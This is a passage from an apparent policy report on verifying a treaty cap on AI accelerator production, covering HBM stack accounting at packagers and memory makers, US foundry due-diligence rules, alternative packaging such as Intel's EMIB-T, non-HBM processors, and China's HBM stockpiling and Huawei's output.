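Unfinished packages are the hardest to account for. At 10 million stacks per 13-week quarter and eight weeks between packaging and sale, about 6.2 million stacks are inside unfinished or unsold packages at any time. Epoch AI's range of six to ten weeks gives 4.6 million to 7.7 million. A 2 percent error in counting the 6.2 million would be over 120,000 stacks, more than the gap in the example.

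The delay matters even more when production is growing. Jun He says that TSMC has nearly doubled CoWoS capacity each year for three years. If output doubles in a year, it grows by about 11 percent in eight weeks. Memory received this quarter would then exceed the memory in this quarter's finished packages by roughly 10 percent, or a million stacks, even if nobody cheated. So besides comparing deliveries with sales, inspectors have to take inventory of the line at the beginning and end of each period, by checking a sample of its contents against its log. Ideally, they would choose the time and give no warning.

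A running total of unexplained losses also helps inspectors detect diversion. Timing errors tend to reverse, since a package missed in March turns up in the June count, but diverted stacks stay missing. If somebody removes 100,000 stacks a quarter, the unexplained total reaches 400,000 after four quarters, while a 2 percent error in counting unfinished packages stays near 120,000 at constant output. A loss that inspectors could not distinguish from noise in one quarter would probably be visible within a year.

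The company that packages the memory may not be the one that buys it. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes about three-quarters of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and about half of the GPU raw materials to HBM. At $17 a gigabyte, that HBM would amount to about 84 million gigabytes, or 2.3 million stacks of the type in the B300. Inspectors therefore have to count memory wherever it is stored, regardless of whose accounts it appears in.

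### A second count at the memory makers

A packaging company that reports both the memory stacks it receives and the accelerators it makes can hide some accelerators by also leaving out the stacks used in them, so its records still balance. A separate count of stacks at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron exposes the omission. Inspectors can record each stack's serial number and destination at its last test. If the memory makers shipped 10.1 million stacks and the packaging plants declared 10 million, 100,000 are missing.

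To hide output, a memory maker and a packaging company would have to falsify matching records, usually in different countries. Counting HBM both when it leaves the memory maker and when it reaches the packaging company would also reveal deliveries to an undeclared plant. This check offers less protection where one company or government controls both stages. Inspectors should therefore treat Samsung's internal transfers of HBM as shipments and count them at both ends.

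The memory maker could also produce stacks without declaring them. Accounting for the DRAM dies that go into stacks would help, but losses are larger at this stage. If 69 percent of twelve-die stacks work, as in the earlier example, nearly a third of the dies are scrapped, and a small diversion is easy to hide among them. For HBM4, the base dies provide a better check, since each stack needs exactly one. SK Hynix can make no more stacks than the number of base dies TSMC delivers to it, adjusted for stocks. Substrates similarly limit the number of accelerators, since each package needs one.

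### The foundry due-diligence rule

US law already relies on packaging companies to check what chip factories make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these checks in January 2025, in what is known as the foundry due-diligence rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The rule covers exports and doesn't limit production, but it shows what governments can ask chip factories and packaging companies to confirm about each other.

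According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Huawei obtained millions of computing dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products. Sophgo's wafers were worth roughly $500 million. An accurate count of TSMC's wafers would not have exposed this, because the deception was about what the dies were and who would receive them.

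Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A designer could also order a die just below the threshold and pay another company to combine it with others in one package. Foundries often could not check performance themselves, because some contracts forbid them to analyse a customer's design file and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS therefore turned to facts that manufacturers can verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can determine the transistor count with the packaging company.

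Under the rule, a foundry or packaging contractor must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. It can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or meets the conditions for temporary "authorized" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other listed destinations, and verifies the transistor count.
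- A contractor on BIS's approved list packages the chip and verifies the transistor count.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that companies apply to join the lists and that BIS admits those it considers unlikely to divert chips. According to the law firm WSGR, a foundry that does the packaging must attest that the finished package contains either fewer than 30 billion transistors or no HBM, and a further condition applies. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres. At the same density, 30 billion would take up about 305 square millimetres, so a packager that knows the process can estimate the transistor count from the size of the dies.

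The foundry rule's legal status was unclear for more than a year. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval. The committee chairman warned in a letter of August 2026 that foundries might conclude that the foundry rule had lapsed too, although as far as he knew TSMC and others had continued to follow it.

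With a new rule on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption about advanced logic chips and reduced the number of ways to overcome it. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. The foundry rule is therefore in force in a stricter form while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

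For a production cap, the approved list of packagers would be a useful starting point for declaring sites, and packagers already verify the kind of information a treaty would need to separate accelerators from other products. But the rule does not test whether a company has declared all its output. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the aim as direct visibility, so that BIS no longer depends solely on what designers and end users attest. In practice BIS still receives an attestation, now from a company with less reason to lie, but a packager would have more reason to lie if its own quota were at stake.

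Another US rule, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a declaration of output. Exporters that want to sell certain AI chips to China must certify how many units they have shipped in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). They must also show that the exports will not divert foundry capacity from more advanced products for American customers. The rule gives governments some experience of requesting production data, though only from companies that want a licence.

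### Trade secrets and the number of contractors

Manufacturers would object that inspections expose trade secrets. The material balance reveals a plant's yield, which can be calculated from the numbers of good and failed packages. Output by product shows how well each customer's products are selling, and an unreleased accelerator's registered design reveals a competitor's plans. Under a treaty between the United States and China, some inspectors might also come from a country that is trying to build the same industry.

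Inspectors could do without much of the sensitive information. They need the number of dies and stacks in a package, which they can confirm by X-ray without seeing the design file or learning how the circuits work. They do not need the process temperatures, pressures and materials. They could report only the total quota used and whether the account balances. A plant could also give them a digital fingerprint of each day's production log, a short code that changes if the log changes, and open only the logs for days that inspectors pick at random. The company could not then rewrite a log undetected after learning that it had to show it.

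In a stricter model from arms control, inspectors stay outside the plant. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement under which American and Soviet monitors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants but could not enter the plants or the trucks. Monitors could similarly check a packaging plant's deliveries, finished goods and scrap. But an accelerator, unlike a missile, is small enough to fit in a coat pocket, so they would have to check parcels and people too. They also could not see how much stock was building up inside.

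A mixed arrangement seems more practical, with cameras and seals covering the storerooms, the scrap cage and idle machines, and inspectors entering only to take stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 23,000 seals and round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear facilities. HBM stacks are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, much of which is liquid or powder that inspectors have to measure. Stacks are separate objects with serial numbers, so a careful count should be exact.

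The spread of packaging to contractors is a more serious problem because it is getting worse. If the June 2026 estimates are right, contractors will have between a quarter and a third of total capacity. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that ASE's CoWoS capacity would more than triple to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month. It also reported that contractors had begun placing dies on wafers, a harder step that TSMC had mostly kept in-house. According to DIGITIMES, Amkor has orders from Nvidia, and SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company, has orders from Huawei.

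Some accelerators may now pass through two companies' plants. To avoid double counting, the treaty should attribute each one to the plant that joins the computing dies to the HBM, regardless of who adds the substrate later. The memory account must also balance at that plant.

Counting HBM at the memory makers makes packaging contractors easier to supervise. However many contractors there are, inspectors could use delivery records from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to find the plants that receive their memory. A treaty could forbid memory makers to ship to unlicensed plants, much as the US rule gives approved contractors an easier route. This would not cover contractors that get their memory from producers outside the agreement. Governments would also have reason to license few plants, because inspectors would have to count the unfinished packages at each one.

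## Accelerators built without CoWoS or without HBM

A quota on CoWoS or HBM limits AI computing power only if companies cannot build good accelerators without them. Google has used CoWoS for years but plans to package an upcoming TPU with Intel's EMIB-T process, so that chip would count toward a quota on HBM but not one on CoWoS. Nvidia and Cerebras sell processors that use neither CoWoS nor HBM, some of which can train models.

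### Intel's EMIB-T

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) places the computing dies and HBM stacks directly on the package substrate, without an interposer. Small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies, carry the fine wiring. All other signals run through the substrate, where the wiring is coarser than in a CoWoS-L interposer (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*).

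In the original EMIB, current has to flow around the bridges to reach the edges of the dies, where the HBM connects. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges, so power can come from directly below. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, report Intel's claim that this reduces voltage loss by 68 to 80 percent. They consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, although TSMC is still ahead in building capacitors and voltage regulators into the package.

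Intel has shipped more than 150 million products that use its older packaging processes, but EMIB-T is only now entering production. At a briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said it had started making the first batches of a package about 120 millimetres square and had validated HBM from all three memory makers for packages of this class. It plans to increase production in 2027. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) notes that Intel did not name the customer or give the yield at this size. Intel will also spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, Malaysia, according to Kwon's *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (2026).

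The best-documented product is Google's TPU code-named Humufish, which some analysts call TPU v9 and others TPU v8e. TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026) reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer working on Humufish with Google, confirmed on 31 July that it was using EMIB-T for its AI chip programme. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* relays a report that Google has ordered more than 3 million units for 2028.

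Packaging an order of 3 million accelerators with CoWoS would take 200,000 wafers at 15 accelerators per wafer, or about 330,000 if each interposer measured 5.5 reticle fields. If a quota held CoWoS at the roughly 560,000 wafers that the four largest chip designers used in 2025, filling this one order without CoWoS would add the equivalent of 36 to 60 percent of the quota.

Forecasts of total demand for this TPU differ widely. TrendForce cites an analyst's estimate that Google will order 12 to 15 million in 2028. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) forecasts only about 5 million that year for Humufish and an earlier TPU combined, though it may count only the units that MediaTek handles.

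Microsoft also agreed in November to use EMIB for its own AI chips (Shilov, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites a report that Intel will package about a quarter of Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028.

Reports on EMIB-T's yield conflict, partly because they measure different things. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put the yield at 90 percent in technology validation, the stage before production. Intel is aiming for the yield of ordinary chip packages, which is generally above 98 percent. In *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, Kuo expects going from 90 to 98 percent to be harder than reaching 90. According to TrendForce, Intel's chief executive said by the end of July that the process had met its yield and reliability targets. Liu reported in *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028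 ASIC ramp* (2026) that MediaTek called the yield very good.

In September, however, DIGITIMES reported that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup because the yield of EMIB-T substrates was lagging. Both accounts could be true, since Intel could be good at attaching dies but still short of good substrates. An EMIB-T substrate contains the bridges, so it is harder to make than an ordinary one. *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026) described reports in October that a design change could also delay the chip. In December, Intel said its substrate yield was above its year-end target, but Kwon gives no figure for the yield or the target. The best CoWoS yields are 98 to 99 percent.

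The expected date for mass production has also slipped. DIGITIMES and Counterpoint Research both gave late 2027, but MediaTek said on a call in October that high-volume production was on track for the first quarter of 2028, according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). Liu's *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (2026) reports that the call also addressed rumours about EMIB yields. Large-scale production outside CoWoS is therefore probably a little over a year away, and Google can still fall back on TSMC if it can get the capacity.

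### AMD, Samsung and ASE

AMD built a large accelerator, the MI250X, without CoWoS in 2021. It uses an "elevated fanout bridge", a small piece of silicon in a moulded layer on top of the substrate, to connect the computing die to the HBM. Because the bridge is not buried in the substrate, a packaging contractor can use ordinary substrates. SPIL, the ASE subsidiary, reportedly did the packaging. The MI250X has eight HBM stacks, and tens of thousands of its computing dies run in Frontier, a US government supercomputer. AMD moved to CoWoS with its next generation, the MI300, in 2023.

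ASE offers a similar process called FOCoS-Bridge. In 2023 it demonstrated a package with two processors and eight HBM stacks, as many stacks as a Blackwell accelerator has. A demonstration is weak evidence of yield in volume production, but ASE has relevant experience because it also does CoWoS work for TSMC's customers.

Samsung's I-Cube packaging process uses either a full silicon interposer or bridges. Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, uses the interposer version for an accelerator with four computing dies and 144 gigabytes of HBM. Samsung makes logic dies, HBM and packages, so it could build a complete accelerator without TSMC. Ahmad and colleagues describe Samsung's design for an eight-layer silicon interposer for HBM4E, the memory generation after HBM4, which suggests that Samsung intends to stay in this business.

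AMD, ASE and Samsung are all well behind TSMC in scale. They matter more because their production could grow under a quota than because of what escapes the count today.

### Defining packaging by its function

A quota on "CoWoS" would not count any of these packages, and a longer list of brand names would miss any process introduced or renamed later. The treaty therefore has to define the packaging by what it does, which is to join computing dies to each other or to fast memory with very dense wiring. The area definition proposed earlier already does this, because it measures the smallest rectangle around everything that such wiring connects.

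EMIB also shows why a cap should not count wafers. One of Intel's test bridges measures 3 by 18 millimetres, so a wafer has room for at most about 1,300 of them. Intel's 120-millimetre package uses about 20 bridges, according to Kwon. One wafer of bridges that size could therefore supply roughly 60 such packages, while a CoWoS wafer holds only five interposers of 9.5 reticle fields. A quota that counted both kinds of wafer alike would give Intel's customers about twelve times as many large packages per wafer as CoWoS customers would get. Small bridges also save money because they waste almost none of a round wafer, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*.

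Inspectors would also have to measure the area themselves, because accepting each company's own reticle figure would undercount Intel's packages. Intel describes its new package as nine reticle fields, which according to GeekRadar is the combined area of the computing and memory silicon. TSMC's figures refer to the interposer, which is larger than the silicon on top of it. Nine fields are 7,722 square millimetres, but Intel's whole package covers 14,400, or nearly 17 fields. The area of the rectangle in the proposed definition would be between those two figures.

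A limit on wire width has its own weakness, because designers can send data faster over fewer wires. Ahmad and colleagues describe a custom form of HBM by the chip designer Marvell that moves 4.1 terabytes per second over 1,024 lines. Standard HBM4E would need 2,048 lines for the same speed. Marvell's wires are 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart, so the definition would still cover them. A later design with even faster signals might need so few wires that they could be wider than the limit.

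A safer rule would count every package that connects a processor directly to HBM, however dense its wiring, using the US definition of HBM by bandwidth density. The wiring-density test would then be needed only for packages that join computing dies without HBM. Some of these are server processors, but others could be parts of an accelerator.

None of the processes described so far weakens a quota on HBM. Humufish, the MI250X and the Rebellions chip all need HBM stacks, and inspectors at the memory makers would count those stacks however they were later packaged. Counting HBM therefore has a considerable advantage over counting packaging, as long as accelerators need HBM.

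### Processors with other memory

The alternatives to HBM are GDDR7, which graphics cards use; LPDDR, which phones use; and SRAM, which chipmakers build into the processor die. The table compares four processors that use these memories with two that use HBM. The figures come from the manufacturers' specifications, and some are converted from other number formats.

| Processor | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Computing speed, trillion FLOP/s | Main use |
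|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 (16-bit) | Training and inference |
| B200 | HBM3E | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 (16-bit) | Training and inference |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, server version | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | About 500 (16-bit) | Inference, graphics, smaller training runs |
| Nvidia GB10 | LPDDR5X | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | About 125 (16-bit) | Development on a desktop |
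| Nvidia Groq 3 | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 1,200 (8-bit) | Generating tokens |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 125,000 (16-bit, with sparsity) | Training and inference |

The WSE-3's rating assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

The RTX PRO 6000 is the most serious way around an HBM quota because it is an ordinary product that has been on sale since 2025. Its memory chips sit around the processor on a circuit board, so it needs no interposer. Two of these cards have about the same computing speed and memory bandwidth as one H100, and more than twice the memory. They use nearly twice as much logic silicon, since each card's die is about 750 square millimetres and the H100's is 814. They also exchange data more slowly, because each card can send about 64 gigabytes per second over its standard connector,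 while an H100 can send 450 over Nvidia's own links.

A quota on GDDR7 would be a poor way to close this gap. Nvidia uses the same die design, also with GDDR7, in the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. The quota would therefore cover gaming computers unless the treaty exempted gaming cards, and that exemption would leave a large supply of dies that someone could put on a different board.

LPDDR is slower but cheap for its capacity, and it suits companies that want to run large models at moderate speed. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, an inference card with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, for release in 2026. Intel announced Crescent Island, an inference GPU with 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, with customer samples planned for the second half of 2026. Neither company's announcement included a bandwidth figure. The GB10 in the table, which Nvidia sells in a small desktop computer,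 has a twelfth of the H100's bandwidth.

SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. A 400-gigabyte model would fill 800 Groq 3 chips or ten WSE-3s. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, an American start-up, in December 2025, and announced the Groq 3 in March 2026 for release later that year. Nvidia sells racks of 256 Groq chips to accompany its Rubin GPUs, which still use HBM. An HBM quota would therefore limit this combination, but the Groq chips would let each Rubin GPU serve more users. Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4 nm process, so a quota on TSMC's wafers would not cover it either.

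Cerebras makes the WSE-3 from almost an entire wafer, on TSMC's 5 nm process. Customers have trained models on the chip, which receives the parameters one layer at a time from separate memory outside the wafer. Most of Cerebras's recent business is in inference, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of its computing capacity through 2028. A quota on HBM or advanced packaging would not cover these chips, but under a quota on logic wafers each WSE-3 would count as one wafer.

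### Reading a model's weights

A language model with 400 billion parameters, or weights, stored at 8 bits each takes up 400 gigabytes. If the model uses every weight for each token, the processors have to read all 400 gigabytes to generate one token for one user. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens the reading time on every kind of memory. When several chips share the model, they read their parts at the same time.

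| | B200 with HBM | RTX PRO 6000 with GDDR7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to hold the weights | 3 | 5 |
| Combined bandwidth | 24 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Time to read the weights once | 17 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Highest speed for one user | 60 tokens a second | 20 tokens a second |
| Chips needed for 60 tokens a second | 3 | 15 |

Five cards are enough to run the model, but matching the speed of three B200s takes fifteen. In practice the cards would do worse because the chips have to exchange results over slow links at every layer. An operator with patient users could still accept 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

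When the processors read a prompt, by contrast, they can handle all of its tokens together, so they need to read the weights only once. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 2 × 400 billion × 10,000 = 8 quadrillion operations. Three B200s can perform 13.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.6 seconds, while reading the weights takes 0.017 seconds and happens at the same time.

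Now suppose the B200 had as much memory as it does now, but with the GDDR7 card's speed of 1.6 terabytes per second. Reading the weights would take 0.083 seconds. This is still much less than the time for the arithmetic, so processing the prompt would take about as long as before. But the chips would generate only 12 tokens a second for a single user instead of 60.

Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025, around this difference. The chip has 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 and performs 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. It was meant to read prompts and pass the results to GPUs with HBM, which would generate the answers. Nvidia planned to release it at the end of 2026, but at its conference in March the company instead promoted the Groq 3, which speeds up generation. Amazon and Cerebras announced a similar split that month, with Amazon's Trainium chips reading the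 prompts and Cerebras's wafers generating the answers.

Training resembles reading a prompt, because the processors work through thousands of tokens each time they read the weights. It also needs memory for intermediate results and fast links between chips, so GDDR7 cards are at a disadvantage in large runs. This is more because of their links than their memory, and a company could design a GDDR7 accelerator with better links. An HBM quota would therefore slow token generation the most, although proponents of a cap mainly want to slow training.

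### How a quota would change designs

Designers chose HBM when they could buy as much as they could afford, but a quota would make the permitted accelerators more expensive. In the example, fifteen GDDR7 cards do the work of three B200s, so the cards are cheaper once a B200 costs more than five of them, leaving aside power and servers. Power raises the break-even price, because fifteen cards at up to 600 watts each draw up to 9 kilowatts, three times as much as three B200s at 1,000 watts each. For training or reading prompts, the cards become worthwhile at a lower B200 price, since four or five of them match the arithmetic of one B200 and fast memory is less important.

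Companies could also use less HBM in each accelerator. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a custom base die under an HBM stack can connect the processor to additional LPDDR. AMD's MI450 and MI500 will support LPDDR to increase memory capacity. If the quota counted gigabytes of HBM, a designer could halve the HBM in each accelerator, put less urgent data in LPDDR and build twice as many accelerators. Each would generate tokens more slowly but keep its full computing speed. Companies would probably try this partial substitution first, because it needs the smallest change to existing products.

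Defenders of a narrow quota can reply that new designs take years, and Humufish is an example. In April 2026, Counterpoint Research described the project as still in design and qualification, nearly two years before MediaTek expects high-volume production, even though Intel had been making older forms of EMIB for years. A company that started on a new GDDR7 accelerator when a treaty was signed might need longer, and governments could use that time to amend the treaty.

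The delay is shorter for packaging than for the processor. Tom's Hardware quotes Mark Gardner, a packaging vice president at Intel's foundry business, as saying in 2025 that Intel was already producing packages for chips designed for CoWoS. According to TrendForce, TSMC has cut its development time for a new generation of CoWoS from about two years to one. There would be no delay for the RTX PRO 6000, since Nvidia already makes it and could make more.

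A second reply is that every substitute still needs logic wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected the wafer shortage to last about two years from March 2026. While it lasts, a company that switches to another package or another memory cannot produce more computing dies than before, so the shortage would provide part of the limit on production that the quota is meant to impose.

But the quota would free wafers. If it prevented Nvidia from making a million B200s, which have two large dies each, TSMC would have spare capacity for about two million dies on its 5 nm process. Nvidia uses the same process for the RTX PRO 6000. Two million of these cards would have a combined speed of a billion trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format, compared with 2.25 billion trillion for the million B200s. The substitutes would restore 44 percent of the computing speed the quota was meant to remove.

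Memory supply would not prevent this. Two million cards need 192 million gigabytes of GDDR7, the same amount as the HBM in a million B200s. TrendForce reported that GDDR7 takes 1.7 times the wafer capacity of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte. HBM takes three to four times, so memory makers would need only about half the wafers that the quota had freed. They would have to change masks and install more testing equipment, but that would be easier than building a factory.

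The 44 percent figure holds only if Nvidia uses all of the spare capacity for these cards and customers want them. Demand would be weaker among companies that train on tens of thousands of connected chips. But a purpose-built accelerator with GDDR7 could exceed 44 percent, because the RTX PRO 6000 uses some of its silicon for graphics circuits that AI does not need.

An HBM quota would therefore need a second rule for processors without HBM. The simplest would limit computing speed per chip. The RTX PRO 6000 has a total processing performance of about 8,000, half that of an H100 but above the threshold of 4,800 in US export controls. Smaller chips would stay below such a limit, and so would the original Groq chip made by GlobalFoundries, whose total processing performance is roughly 3,000 at 16-bit and 6,000 at 8-bit.

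That last chip would pass only if the treaty rated chips in the 16-bit format alone, so the limit should apply to a chip's highest score in any format, as it does under the US rules.

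## Production and stockpiles outside the cap

A quota also misses accelerators built from parts bought before it began, or with memory and packaging from undeclared plants. The closest precedent is the US restriction on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, which began in December 2024. Chinese companies bought so much memory before the deadline that Huawei, the country's leading maker of accelerators, probably increased its output in 2025. By late 2026, Chinese companies were short of memory and paying several times the normal price for some of it.

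### The restriction of December 2024

Earlier US controls covered finished accelerators and chipmaking machines but did not restrict most memory sales. Huawei got its HBM from the same three companies as Nvidia, mainly Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Since December 2024, companies have needed a US licence to sell advanced HBM to any customer in China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, and the US normally refuses. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron because the Korean companies make their chips with American equipment.

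The rule identifies advanced HBM by its bandwidth density. CSIS concludes that the rule bars HBM2E and everything newer, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say it bars only HBM newer than HBM2E. Buyers in China can still get the older HBM2 if they don't use it for AI.

The restriction applies only to HBM sold on its own, so China can still import memory inside finished accelerators when other rules allow it. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sends three million H200s there in 2026. At six stacks each, they would contain 18 million HBM stacks, more than Chinese companies are thought to have stockpiled. The restriction therefore limits China's own accelerator production more than its imports. A production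 cap would not have this gap, because inspectors would count the H200s where TSMC packages them.

### Purchases before the deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. Epoch AI and AI Frontiers give the same number without an independent count, so all three figures probably come from one estimate.

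Seven million stacks in a month is surprisingly high, since TSMC, which packages most of the world's accelerators, used about 10 million in a whole quarter of 2025. Samsung must have had a large stock ready to send to China, or else the figure covers a longer period. Patel and colleagues also write of Samsung exporting as much as it could "in that one quarter".

Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early 2024, ahead of the expected controls, according to reports cited in The Asia Business Daily's August 2024 article *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win orders from the main Western accelerator makers.

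Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. If the December figure is right, more than half of the total arrived after the United States announced the restriction. Huawei's main accelerator at the time, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 accelerators. That exceeds the highest estimate of Huawei's total accelerator shipments in 2025. According to a CSIS report cited by TrendForce, industry sources said Huawei considered its stored HBM sufficient for a year's production.

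Some HBM kept reaching China through intermediaries after the deadline. Patel and colleagues believe the route they identified closed in 2025, but they do not rule out others.

The US government left much less time between announcing and enforcing a rule on AI chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster, a 30-day grace period covers only certain shipments that were already on their way. The rule's new control on data centres excludes HBM, so the main restriction on memory is still the one from 2024.

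### Chinese accelerator output in 2025 and 2026

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, an increase of 59 percent in the first full year of the restriction. They wrote in September 2025, so the second figure is partly a forecast. The number of computing dies grew faster, because most of the 2024 accelerators were 910Bs, which have one die, while 653,000 of those in 2025 were 910Cs, which have two. Huawei could do this because it had stockpiled dies as well as memory, with 2.9 million dies from TSMC that were obtained in violation of US export controls.

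Other estimates for 2025 are much lower. McGuire cites estimates of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. He also credits SemiAnalysis, which published the 805,000 figure, with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000. The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, so nobody outside China can say with confidence how much output grew.

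The memory shortage was already reducing Huawei's production in 2025. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have shipped 1,175,000 accelerators with enough HBM, so the shortage cut shipments by about a third. They expected a far larger effect in 2026, when China would have used up its foreign memory. They forecast about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs for that year, compared with more than 5 million with enough memory.

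Evidence on what happened in 2026 comes mostly from prices and sales. The 910C had sold out in China by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the release of a new training chip but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed sharp price increases at Huawei and its rival Cambricon to the cost of HBM. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent.

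These increases do not measure the effect of the restriction, because memory prices rose worldwide in 2026. The premium that Chinese companies pay is a better sign of it. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more.

The premium also suggests that other kinds of memory are poor substitutes. Chinese designers could have built accelerators around GDDR or LPDDR, but they preferred to pay heavily for HBM. Patel and colleagues consider both alternatives unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Nvidia did plan a GDDR7 chip for the Chinese market after the United States restricted the H20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). But the Chinese government effectively blacklisted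 a related Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, so buyers never had a free choice between GDDR and HBM.

Analysts disagree about which input limits Ascend production. Patel and colleagues say it is HBM. They estimate that the Chinese foundry SMIC could process 45,000 advanced logic wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000. They also point to the 2025 trade talks, in which China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

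McGuire gives more weight to a shortage of logic dies. Huawei planned its 2026 chips, the 950PR and 950DT, with less computing power than the 910C. McGuire thinks this could mean that SMIC was struggling to make advanced dies, and that most or all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips had come from TSMC. Huawei might equally have chosen a less demanding design to get more chips from each wafer. The reports from autumn 2026 suggest that memory was the tighter limit, since a company without enough dies would have little reason to pay several times the normal price for HBM. Dies may also be scarce, because Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026.

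### China's own memory and packaging

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of ordinary DRAM and the fourth largest in the world, with 10 percent of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun to make HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters was more cautious in late October, reporting that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than the foreign product.

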